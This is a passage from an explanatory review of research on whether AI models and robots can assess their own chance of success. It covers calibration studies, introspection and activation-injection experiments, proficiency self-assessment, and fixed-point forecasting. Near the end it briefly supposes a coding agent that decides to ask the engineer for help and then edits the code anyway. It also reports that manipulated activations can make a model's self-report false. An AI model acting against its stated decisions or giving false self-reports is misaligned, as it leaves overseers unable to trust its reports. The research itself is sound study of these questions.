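This score is 0 if confidence carries no information about whether an answer is right. The four models, all small and from 2024 or earlier, scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on the trivia questions.

The same paper used a program to grade the answers, and it marked wrong 53 percent of the answers that people judged correct from one model and 26 percent from another. It often failed when the right answer was inside a longer sentence. Cacioli had reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence. After the correction in July 2026, this relationship weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other.

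### How well models discriminate

Yona and colleagues reviewed AUROC values for factual questions and found that most were between 0.70 and 0.85. In one study, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. In others, GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. These values are far better than chance, but in a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 had to withhold about half its right answers to cut its error rate from 25 to 5 percent. The studies date from 2024 and 2025, and the models are now old.

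Evidence on newer models is thinner. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) includes results for two models from mid-2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90, with an average of 98.5, and 83 percent were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely. It was right on 95 percent of the 97 answers it rated 90 or higher and on 65 percent of the 20 it rated in the eighties. If answers in the same band count as ties, Fable 5 has an AUROC of about 0.72. GPT-5.6 Sol has an AUROC of 0.5 because all its answers fall in one band, though differences within that band, such as between 95 and 99, might help separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

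Other results from the second half of 2026 are similar or worse. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.79 on mathematics when it rated its confidence after solving a problem. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.71 for a version of GPT-5.6 Sol on open mathematical conjectures, but there the model gave its confidence in advance. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gave six models the narrow task of judging an author's age from a text. For five of them, confidence either had no relation to accuracy or was higher on wrong answers. The tasks differ too much to show whether discrimination has improved since GPT-4, but the results don't suggest that the newest models score above the earlier range.

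Results look much better on tests that let models abstain. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) is a benchmark of factual questions that penalizes wrong guesses and lets models abstain. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs the benchmark, reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave about as many wrong answers as right ones. According to the company, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 67 by late 2026.

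Much of this gain comes from added knowledge. Fable 5.2 answered 79 percent of the questions correctly, up from 67 percent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.2 was wrong on about 12 percent and Fable 5.1, which scored 43, was wrong on about 24 percent. That leaves about 9 percent for each model that were neither right nor wrong. Fable 5.2 therefore held back on about 43 percent of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 27 percent for Fable 5.1, which could reflect better monitoring or simply more caution. Yona and colleagues argue that most progress on factual questions has come from adding knowledge, and these figures partly fit that view.

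An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest hallucination rate, at 1 percent. A model can reach a rate that low by declining to answer almost every question it can't answer correctly, along with many that it can.

### The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery

To separate selective caution from general caution, an evaluator has to compare how a model treats its right and wrong answers. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, did this for 20 models available in early 2026, using 524 questions in six areas, including learning, attention and social understanding. In five of the areas, each model answered and then decided whether to keep or withdraw the answer, and whether to bet on it. The main measure is

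withdrawal difference = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn.

Five models, including four of Google's Gemini models, kept at least 95 percent of their answers, whether right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 instead withdrew 91 to 99 percent of its answers, even though nearly all of them were correct. Eight models withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones by at least 15 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at 39 points. The other six models were in between.

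Cacioli interprets the first pattern as monitoring without control. But the battery records only what the models chose, so it can't distinguish a model that ignored a warning signal from one that never had one. The published sample questions also offer no reward for withdrawing a wrong answer, and a model that is usually right has little reason to withdraw its answers.

In the sixth area, models first chose whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for quarter credit. Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6 percent of the time, which Cacioli describes as monitoring without regulation. But answering directly may have been the sensible choice, since Sonnet scored 0.91 out of 1 and a model that expects to be right more than half the time loses credit by taking a hint.

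The paper describes the rankings for accuracy and monitoring as "largely inverted", but its own correlation between accuracy and the withdrawal difference is 0.16, which is close to no relationship. It also cites the trivia study as independent support for the inversion, but Cacioli has since withdrawn that result. The paper is still useful because it shows that models with similar accuracy can treat their own errors very differently, which accuracy scores don't measure.

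### Reasoning, size and later training

Models that reason at length before answering might monitor themselves better, since working through a problem can expose mistakes. Attempting a problem does help a model rate it. In *Beyond Calibration*, Sonnet 4.6's ratings had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, before it attempted the mathematics problems and 0.79 afterward. *CALIBER* (2026) found a similar effect in models trained to estimate their confidence before and after reasoning. Their confidence rose more on questions they got right than on those they got wrong.

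Training a model to reason seems to change how cautious it is, in either direction, without reliably improving its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analyzed 15,282 pieces of written reasoning from 15 models. After such training, models corrected themselves and admitted uncertainty more often, but the admissions were often unrelated or negatively related to correctness. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which long reasoning improved accuracy but made self-assessment worse, though it used only digit-manipulation tasks. In the battery, the ordinary version of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model had a withdrawal difference of 29.5 points, and the reasoning version had 1.5. DeepSeek's reasoning model withdrew almost all its answers, while its ordinary counterpart kept 98 percent of its answers in the calibration task.

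The evidence on model size is also mixed. Liu and colleagues find that larger models generally do better on metacognitive tests, but they have few data points, with a gap in size between the small open models and the very large private ones. In the battery's calibration task, the withdrawal difference rose with size from 17 to 28 points among the GPT-5.4 models and stayed around 17 or 18 among Google's Gemma models. It fell from 30 to 11 among the Qwen models, but the largest of these was built for coding, so size was not the only difference.

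After a model's initial training on text, developers usually train it further on instructions and human preferences. Liu and colleagues list this further training as one possible cause of overconfidence. The corrected trivia study tested Llama 3 8B with and without it. The AUROC was slightly lower with the further training (0.833 against 0.847). The information score was much lower for science and technology (0.14 against 0.26) but higher for sports (0.35 against 0.27). One pair of models can't establish a general effect, but these results suggest that an average could hide an effect within individual subjects.

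### One ability or several

Wang's finding of little transfer between subjects is one reason to doubt that self-monitoring is a single general ability. Another is that all four models' confidence in the trivia study was least informative in science and technology. Gemma 2's score ranged from 0.08 there to 0.28 in popular culture. The battery's six areas were also only moderately consistent (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of whether parts of a test agree, was 0.54). Cacioli notes that human metacognition also varies between domains.

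The largest differences are less reliable than they appear because they are based on very few wrong answers. Sonnet 4.6's withdrawal difference was 8 points in one area of the battery and 93 in another, where it got 97.7 percent of 88 questions right. That leaves two wrong answers, and it must have withdrawn both. Another model, GLM-5, went from 0 to 59 points, and the higher figure comes from about five wrong answers. More accurate models make fewer errors, so an evaluator has to ask them more questions to collect enough errors to study.

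Some of the variation may also come from differences in skill. When Servajean and Servajean corrected for skill, the M-ratios of GPT-5 and DeepSeek's model did not differ significantly across the three tasks, although their AUROCs did. The M-ratio of Mistral's model still varied by up to 0.20. All three tasks involved a simple choice about a short sentence, so they are a weak test of generality. The trivia study's information score ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC did, so it may also depend on skill.

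An agent could therefore have a general ability to turn evidence into confidence, yet its confidence could be much more useful on some tasks than on others. Those differences matter most to the engineer, so she would need a record of the agent's confidence and results on repairs like the ones she plans to give it.

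## Where a model's knowledge of itself comes from

The coding agent could have reached its 40 percent estimate in two ways. It might have drawn on its own state, such as the fact that it was generating several incompatible ideas about the cause of the double charges. Or it might have guessed from the description of the fault, since problems with repeated requests are usually hard. An engineer who had never seen the agent at work could make the same guess, but she could not read the agent's state. Privileged access is self-knowledge that draws on a system's internal states and that an outside observer of its behavior would lack.

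### Access and cues in people

Psychologists have had the same dispute about human memory. A student who judges that she will remember a word may be sensing the strength of the memory itself or inferring it from cues such as how familiar the word looks. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites Asher Koriat's 1997 work for the view that apparent insight into one's memory can come from shallow cues. It also cites Nisbett and Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people often make up explanations of their own behavior.

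People may predict whether they will remember a word by sensing the memory directly or by inferring from cues such as the word's familiarity. Familiar words are often easier to remember, so both accounts predict roughly accurate judgments, and researchers can't tell from accuracy alone which is right. Similarly, a language model whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.8 may only be recognizing hard questions. To show that a model has privileged access to its own states, researchers need a test that an outsider with the same information would fail.

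### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B (trained it further on a limited set of examples) to answer questions about what it would do in hypothetical cases. One question asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", so the right answer is "u" if the model would write "Fuji". Llama had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. To give an outside model the same training, they then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about Llama's behavior.

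On tasks that neither model had trained on, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 percent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 percent on GPT-4o, so a difference in general ability can't explain the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, had an advantage of less than one percentage point when predicting itself.

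In another experiment, the team fine-tuned the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behavior. These examples contained no questions about GPT-4o itself. Its predictions then matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent of the time. If it had only memorized a description of itself, its predictions should have stayed closer to the old behavior.

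Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. To predict the second character of its answer, a model would internally compute the word it would write, then work out the character. This would explain why the models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked how long their response would be, or what they would name the main character of a story. A model probably can't compute a whole story before it writes the first word, let alone a software repair that takes hundreds of steps. The models' advantage in predicting themselves also disappeared when the question was whether hints or a user's doubts would change a model's answer. Llama predicted itself with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5 percent.

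*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) questions how far the result generalizes. It objects that a model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so it could be its own best predictor without introspecting. After controlling for how similar the models' internal predictions were, the study found no extra advantage for self-prediction. But it tested linguistic knowledge in models without special training in self-prediction, so it doesn't directly contradict the result from Binder and colleagues, whose models also predicted themselves poorly before training.

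*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic behavior. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misread the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers trained models to predict whether such an edit would change the models' own behavior. The models improved substantially, including on prompts from new sources. This improvement alone does not show privileged access, since a different model trained on the same examples might have improved as much.

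These tests mostly concern what a model will write, but an engineer wants to know whether the answer will be correct. A model can simulate its answer but can't look up the truth to check it. Binder and colleagues mention a 2022 study that compared self-trained and cross-trained models on predicting correctness, with mixed but generally positive results for models at about the level of GPT-3.

### Reporting a chosen activation

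Other researchers ask models about their internal states instead of their behavior. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes thousands of numbers, called activations. A layer's activations are the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional space, and a researcher can measure how far the point lies along any chosen direction.

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted neurofeedback, a technique in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a readout of it. They ran language models on short descriptions of moral and immoral acts and labeled each sentence 0 or 1 according to where the model's activations fell along a chosen direction. They then showed the model a list of labeled sentences and asked it to label a new one.

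Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate as the list grew longer. It did best on the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and worse on directions with no clear meaning, particularly those along which its activations varied little. It was also much less accurate than an ideal observer of the activations could be. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity. They also found that models can shift some of their activations when asked, mostly through the text they write.

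This test's weakness is that the text itself may reveal the label. Anyone who reads "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" can guess that it belongs with the immoral sentences. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's input alone, before any layer had processed it, and these matched or beat Llama on several directions. When they built directions from shuffled labels, to remove any link with meaning, Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always giving the more common label.

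So the original results can be explained without privileged access, but they don't rule it out, since a model with access to only part of its activity could also fail on an arbitrary direction.

The same problem affects *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), which gave models prompts that contradicted their stored knowledge, for example by stating that the capital of France is Rome. The models had to report how strongly each belief was represented inside them, and they were more accurate about themselves than about another model. Singh and colleagues then trained a classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome". In one comparison it was right 57 percent of the time, while Gemma 3 27B was right 48 percent of the time. Singh and colleagues suspect that the names help predict the answer because models have firmer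 knowledge of things that are often written about.

### Noticing an inserted concept

A researcher can avoid this problem by changing a model's activations but not its text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations on a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations on similar prompts about other words. He used the difference as a pattern for "bread". He then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything. He counted a response as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly.

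Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. To check whether the patterns just made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model did not say yes more often.

The result depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey did not explain the experiment and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injection. A deployed agent usually gets no such explanation.

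In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's response and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually called the word an accident, but it more often claimed the word was intentional if he had also injected the matching concept into its activations before the word appeared. This suggests that the model compares its output with its earlier activations, which could help an agent notice when someone has tampered with its record of its own work. The experiment also shows that altering a model's activations can make its report false.

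*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54 percent of usable trials at its best layer, but named the right concept in at most 14 percent at any layer. "Apple" made up three quarters of its wrong guesses. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is.

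Lederman and Mahowald's stricter controls weaken even this conclusion. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say yes when asked whether a different model had received an injection as when asked about itself. In one setting, it claimed 29 percent of the time to feel as though it had hands. They still found layers where Qwen reported injections in itself more often than it said yes to any of the control questions, so a tendency to say yes explains only part of the effect.

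A model's reports about itself also depend on its training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the detection of injections in Gemma 3 27B to two groups of internal features. The first responds to disturbances in many directions and suppresses the second, which produces a default "no". Before its training as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. After this training, it detected about 11 percent of injections in one setting, with no false alarms. Removing the internal direction that drives refusals raised detection to 64 percent and false alarms to 7 percent.

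Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, and its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent with few extra false alarms. A model that denies noticing anything may therefore still contain a usable signal.

Singh and colleagues tested whether that signal is specific to the model's internal state. They told models in the prompt that they were obsessed with some concept, without changing their activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B still often reported an injected thought. When the researchers added manipulated text as a possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish it from a change to its activations. Both may be detecting only that something is odd. Even this general signal would be useful to a coding agent if it appeared more often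 during repairs that later failed, but the researchers did not study task failure.

### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (September 2026) studied confidence by training ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, whether they would answer it correctly. They used five datasets made from science, medical and arithmetic questions with either four or ten options. The test questions came from different categories than the training questions, so a model trained on other medical subjects might, for example, be tested on ophthalmology.

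Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04 on average). After training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of this gain may come from the change in method, because the researchers read the trained confidence from the model's activations rather than from a number it wrote.

They then asked what this trained confidence was measuring. For each question, they recorded two properties of the model's answers. Accuracy was the probability it gave to the correct option. Output consistency was how strongly it favored one option, right or wrong:

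consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −Σ p log p.

Here p is the probability of each option and M is the number of options. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. Suppose it gives 97 percent to one of four options and 1 percent to each of the others. Its consistency is about 0.88 regardless of which option is right, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the favored option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

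On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, trained confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency. On science and medicine, where the test topics were further away, it followed consistency more closely. Qwen3.5-9B shows the difference clearly:

| Test questions | Correlation of confidence with accuracy | Correlation of confidence with consistency |
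|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, four options | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine, four options | 0.81 | 0.94 |

On the medical questions, Qwen's predicted accuracy never fell below chance (25 percent), even though its actual accuracy was close to zero on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option.

Models trained on arithmetic switched to following consistency when tested on science or medicine. The ability to follow consistency appeared early in training and carried over to every other subject, while the ability to follow accuracy developed later and was limited to questions similar to those in training.

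Yax and colleagues interpret consistency tracking as a first-person form of metacognition, in which the model detects how concentrated its own beliefs are. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge, since an outside observer could also learn from past results which topics a model handles badly. In the coding example, the agent might learn from its record that it usually fails at payment code, but that would help it little with a fault in the shop's search page, where it would have to rely on how strongly it favored one repair.

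The first-person interpretation is plausible but not proven, because the main experiments did not include a second model trained to predict the first one's consistency. If different models tend to be inconsistent on the same questions, a second model could predict the first one's consistency from the wording of the questions. The study also tested only small models answering factual questions without written reasoning, so its results may not apply to large models that reason in writing before answering.

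### Whether the source matters

Skeptics hold that a correct self-report is not introspection if an outsider could have produced it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies this standard to a model's sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. A model that reads its own state should judge its temperature more accurately than another model that sees only the same prompt and sentence.

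For Singh and colleagues, introspection also requires a model to represent something about its own states, not merely respond to them. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number exceeds a threshold. Such a rule could detect injections reliably without monitoring anything in this sense. By the same standard, the models in Binder and colleagues' experiments may have had privileged access without introspecting, because simulating an answer uses the same processing as giving one. Lindsey also requires an internal representation of the model's own state, and accepts that his experiments provide only indirect evidence of one.

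A model's forecast of its own behavior can be useful even if it doesn't come from introspection. A surgeon's estimate of her own success rate, for example, is useful even if she took it from her records. Some philosophers think that people learn about their own minds partly by the same kind of inference they use on others. Karvonen and colleagues train models to explain their own behavior without claiming that the models introspect.

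The reply is the stronger position when the goal is reliability. A forecast that separates good repairs from bad ones helps the engineer just as much whether it comes from the agent's internal state or from how the task looks. If a separate program can forecast the agent's failures just as well, she can use that instead. She could also estimate the agent's consistency from outside by comparing repeated attempts at the same repair, so privileged access would mainly save her the extra runs.

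The source of a forecast affects where it is likely to fail. A forecast based on past results may be wrong on unfamiliar work, or after the developer updates the model. One based on the agent's current state could adjust, as GPT-4o's predictions partly did when Binder and colleagues changed its behavior, but it will miss mistakes the agent makes consistently. If every repair the agent can think of contains the same false assumption about how the payment provider handles repeated requests, its internal state may look just as it does when the repair is right. To catch that error, the engineer needs evidence from outside the agent, such as a test that sends the same payment request twice.

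## Calculating one's own chance of success, and the limits set by self-reference

Unlike the coding agent, a delivery robot's planning program often has an explicit model of its task, with a probability for each result of each action. Such a program can calculate its chance of success in advance by simulating the task many times. Any errors in the model carry over into the calculation. The chance of success is also harder to define if the forecast affects what the agent does, because the agent then has to predict the effect of its own prediction.

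### Assessment before, during and after a task

Roboticists call this kind of estimate proficiency self-assessment. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, by Norton, Admoni and colleagues, defines proficiency as the probability and extent of success within a time limit, over a range of conditions, and relative to a standard. In its main example, a robot collects bolts and screws in a bin for a person who builds gearboxes. A proper assessment might be that the robot has a 95 percent chance of filling a bin in ten minutes under normal lighting, since "the robot can fetch bolts" would be too vague for that person.

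A robot can assess itself before, during and after a task. An assessment beforehand helps people decide whether to assign the robot the task. One made during the task lets the robot adapt when conditions change, and one made afterward provides a record for later forecasts.

In *Self-assessment of Proficiency of Intelligent Systems*, Gautam, Crandall and Goodrich add that a robot should be able to explain a failure as well as detect it. They distinguish a wrong model of the world from a wrong encoding of the goal. The robot would record how often each action leads to each result. If these frequencies differ a lot from the probabilities in its model, it should report that the model is wrong. If they match but a separate check keeps finding the task unfinished, the robot should conclude that its internal rewards do not represent what its user wants, and ask to watch a person do the task. This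 diagnosis can be wrong, since the separate check could be faulty or the task could be too hard even with a perfect model and the right rewards. Gautam and colleagues present the method as a preliminary idea and report no experiments.

### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a more developed method, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. In the paper's example, a self-driving truck must deliver doughnuts across a road network while avoiding a motorcycle gang that wants to steal them. A supervisor who doesn't know how the truck's software works decides whether to send it.

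The software represents the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (here, the positions of the truck and the gang), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The truck might lose 100 points for every step on the road and 1,000 if the gang catches it, and gain 1,000 on arrival. A program called a solver then looks for a policy (a rule that assigns an action to each state) with a high expected total reward.

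To assess the likely outcome, the software simulates the policy many times and adds up the rewards in each run. This produces a distribution of total rewards, or returns. The supervisor or designer sets a minimum acceptable return, z*. The software then calculates two averages over all the runs:

UPM = average of max(z − z*, 0), and LPM = average of max(z* − z, 0),

where z is the return of a run. UPM (the upper partial moment) measures how far returns exceed the standard, and LPM (the lower partial moment) how far they fall short. In its simplest form, the outcome score is

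(UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM),

which ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose z* is 0, and the truck earns 50 points in 80 percent of runs and loses 300 in the rest. UPM is 0.8 × 50 = 40, LPM is 0.2 × 300 = 60, and the score is −20/100 = −0.2. The truck meets the standard four times out of five but still gets a negative score, because its failures are so costly.

The score is therefore not a probability of success. UPM − LPM equals the average return minus z*, so the score is positive exactly when the average return is above the standard, z*. The spread of outcomes affects only the score's size, although Israelsen and colleagues introduce the score partly because an average return doesn't show that spread. The score is 1 whenever every simulated return is above z*, even by a single point, although they describe a score of 1 as certainty that the truck will far exceed the standard. For tasks that either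 succeed or fail, they mention a version based on the odds of success, which a supervisor would probably find easier to use.

The simulation shows how well the truck's policy works, but a better policy might exist. Finding the best one can require searching every combination of state and action, so most robots use a solver that approximates it. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) describes how to judge such a solver. Designers run a slower, trusted solver on many known versions of the task, then use the results to train a statistical model that predicts how well the trusted solver would do on a new version. The truck's solver gets a low quality score if its results fall well short of that prediction.

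Neither score can reveal that the model of the task is wrong. If the gang has found a shortcut that is missing from the model, the simulated trucks will arrive safely while the real ones do not. The truck's forecast describes only how it would do if its model were right. The framework therefore includes a third factor, which compares the model's predictions with what the robot observes. The remaining two factors are whether the software has correctly translated the user's wishes into rewards, and how the robot has performed on similar tasks. Israelsen and colleagues give detailed calculations only for the outcome and solver scores, and the earlier work that Israelsen and Ahmed summarize assumes that the model and the rewards are correct.

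The factors also affect one another. A more detailed map may improve the model but give the solver a larger problem, so its solution may be worse unless it gets more computing time.

### Checking assumptions during the task

A robot already at work can look for signs that its model is failing. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues ask designers to list the assumptions behind a robot's programs and write a small check for each one. A mobile robot might assume that its camera image is sharp, that no obstacle moves, and that its wheels turn at the expected speed. Because designers will miss some assumptions, the method also includes checks on overall progress, such as the share of the distance covered.

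The robot compares the current results of these checks with results from its past runs and picks out the most similar moments. For each of these, it knows how long the rest of the run took relative to the plan. If this ratio is η, then

estimated total time = time elapsed + η × planned time remaining.

Suppose the robot has worked for 60 seconds, its planner expects another 80, and the limit is 150 seconds. Four past moments, all equally similar to the present one, have ratios of 1.0, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.0, which give total times of 140, 148, 180 and 220 seconds. Two of the four are within the limit, so the estimated chance of success is 50 percent. In practice, closer matches get more weight.

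Cao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot driving to its charger, another moving through a grid with unreliable steps, and a real robot arm arranging nine blocks on a table. In the driving task, the correlation between the rate of detected violations and completion time was between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four mazes. In all three tasks, the predicted chance of success was, on average, substantially lower in runs that later failed, and the difference appeared early.

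These tests were fairly favorable to the method. The driving robot faced new mazes in the test, but the same kinds of camera and wheel faults as in training. The arm had only 30 training runs and 30 test runs, and no check for a badly calibrated camera because one was hard to build. A fault that affects neither the checks nor visible progress would leave the forecast unchanged. The method also needs past failures to learn from, which may be hard to collect for a robot whose failures are dangerous.

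Israelsen and colleagues object that a complex robot may depend on a huge number of assumptions, and that checking them all could take more computation than the task itself. Cao and colleagues reply, in effect, that Factorized Machine Self-Confidence still lacks a systematic way to find and combine all the relevant factors. Both criticisms seem right, but the methods suit different stages of a task. Simulation can produce a forecast before the robot moves, and assumption checks can revise that forecast when the world turns out to differ from the model.

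### When the forecast changes the outcome

In these examples, the truck's score goes to the supervisor, but Israelsen and colleagues deliberately leave it out of the truck's own decisions, so it doesn't affect how the truck drives. An agent with self-control, by contrast, uses its forecasts to make decisions, so a forecast can change the outcome it predicts.

Suppose the coding agent checks its work less carefully when it expects to succeed. If it forecasts success with probability p, its actual chance is

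f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p.

A forecast of 0.9 would be wrong, because the agent would then succeed only 45 percent of the time. A consistent forecast must satisfy p = f(p), which gives 1.5p = 0.9, so p = 0.6. Such a value is called a fixed point. The agent could find it by repeatedly replacing its forecast p with f(p). Starting from 0.9, its next forecasts would be 0.45, 0.675, 0.5625 and so on, each half as far from 0.6 as the one before.

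Repeatedly correcting a forecast does not always lead to a consistent one. With f(p) = 1 − p, the consistent forecast is 0.5, but an agent that started at 0.9 would alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever.

There can also be more than one consistent forecast. Suppose an agent gives up early if it forecasts a chance of success below 0.5, and otherwise persists. It succeeds 10 percent of the time when it gives up early and 80 percent of the time when it persists. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.8 are then both correct if the agent makes them. An evaluator who looked only at calibration would rate an agent that always forecast 0.1 as highly as one that always forecast 0.8, even though the low forecast causes most of the first agent's failures.

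In other cases no fixed forecast is correct. Suppose the agent takes care only when its forecast p is below 0.5, and succeeds with probability 0.9 if it takes care and 0.3 if it doesn't. Then any forecast below 0.5 leads to a success rate of 0.9, and any forecast of 0.5 or more leads to 0.3. The agent could know everything about itself and the task and still have no correct number to report. If the success rate f(p) were a continuous function of the forecast, at least one forecast would be correct, because the graph of f would have to meet the line y = p somewhere between 0 and 1. Here f drops from 0.9 to 0.3 at p = 0.5, so its graph skips over the line without meeting it.

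The agent can make its forecast consistent again by randomizing at the threshold. If it forecasts exactly 0.5 and then takes care with probability q, its chance of success is 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q). This equals 0.5 when q is 1/3, which makes the forecast correct.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, prove a general result of this kind. They were studying programs that try to predict each other in a game. If each program simulates the other, neither simulation ever finishes, and an agent that simulated itself in full, including the step where it simulates itself, would have the same problem. They replace simulation with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs do. Given a program M that outputs 0 or 1 and a probability p, the oracle's answer O(M, p) follows two rules:

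- if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is 1;
- if M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the answer is 0.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. M can itself consult the oracle, even about M.

To apply this to the careless agent, let M output 1 when the agent succeeds, and let the agent take care only if O(M, 0.5) is 0. If the oracle always answered 1, the agent would succeed 30 percent of the time, so the correct answer would be 0. If it always answered 0, the agent would succeed 90 percent of the time, so the correct answer would be 1. The only consistent oracle answers 1 with probability 2/3, which makes the chance of success exactly 0.5.

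Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle obeys these rules for every such program at once. Their proof relies on the rules allowing any answer probability from 0 to 1 at the threshold, which fills the gap left by the jump. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which covers rules that allow a range of values, then guarantees a consistent solution. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives a version of this proof.

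The theorem applies only to programs that finish with probability 1, and it assumes that the oracle's random answers are independent of one another. It shows that a suitable oracle exists but does not provide a practical program for an agent to run. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to construct the answers for some finite sets of questions by solving a game with many players.

An agent can give a consistent forecast and still perform poorly. The randomizing agent succeeds half the time, but it would succeed 90 percent of the time if it always took care, regardless of its forecast. It could also give the engineer two conditional forecasts, 0.9 with care and 0.3 without. Neither depends on p, so both stay correct whatever the agent reports.

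### Predicting a choice while making it

Conditional forecasts do not predict whether the agent will take care. Some philosophers think an agent should not assign a probability to this while it is still deciding. Levi (2007) defends this view in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* with an argument about bets.

Suppose the coding agent can either ask the engineer for help or start editing, and it prefers to ask. Someone offers to sell it a bet that pays $10 if it asks. The agent can buy the bet and then ask, so it profits at any price below $10. Its fair price is therefore $10, however unsure it was beforehand. If fair prices measure degrees of belief, the agent must be certain that it will ask. But Levi also holds that someone who is deliberating must regard every option as a serious possibility. If the agent is certain that it will ask, asking is its only option, and the principles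 of rational choice have no alternatives to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that the agent should have probabilities for its current options.

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, had already examined this argument and objected that an agent willing to take a bet together with an act need not be willing to take the bet by itself. An agent with any doubt about whether it will ask would be unwise to pay $10 for a bet that can return at most $10. Levi replies that, by assumption, the agent can choose the combination of accepting the bet and asking, so there is no room for such a doubt.

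This reply limits the argument to agents that reliably do what they decide. A coding agent might decide to ask and then, several steps later, edit the code anyway. Such an agent would have reason to doubt that it will follow through on a decision, and an estimate of the probability that it will would be useful.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects Levi's view more broadly. One of his replies is that an agent can be certain it will choose the best option before it knows which option is best. The purpose of deliberation is to find that out, and until then each option remains possible. An ideal agent that saw the best option at once would not need to deliberate.

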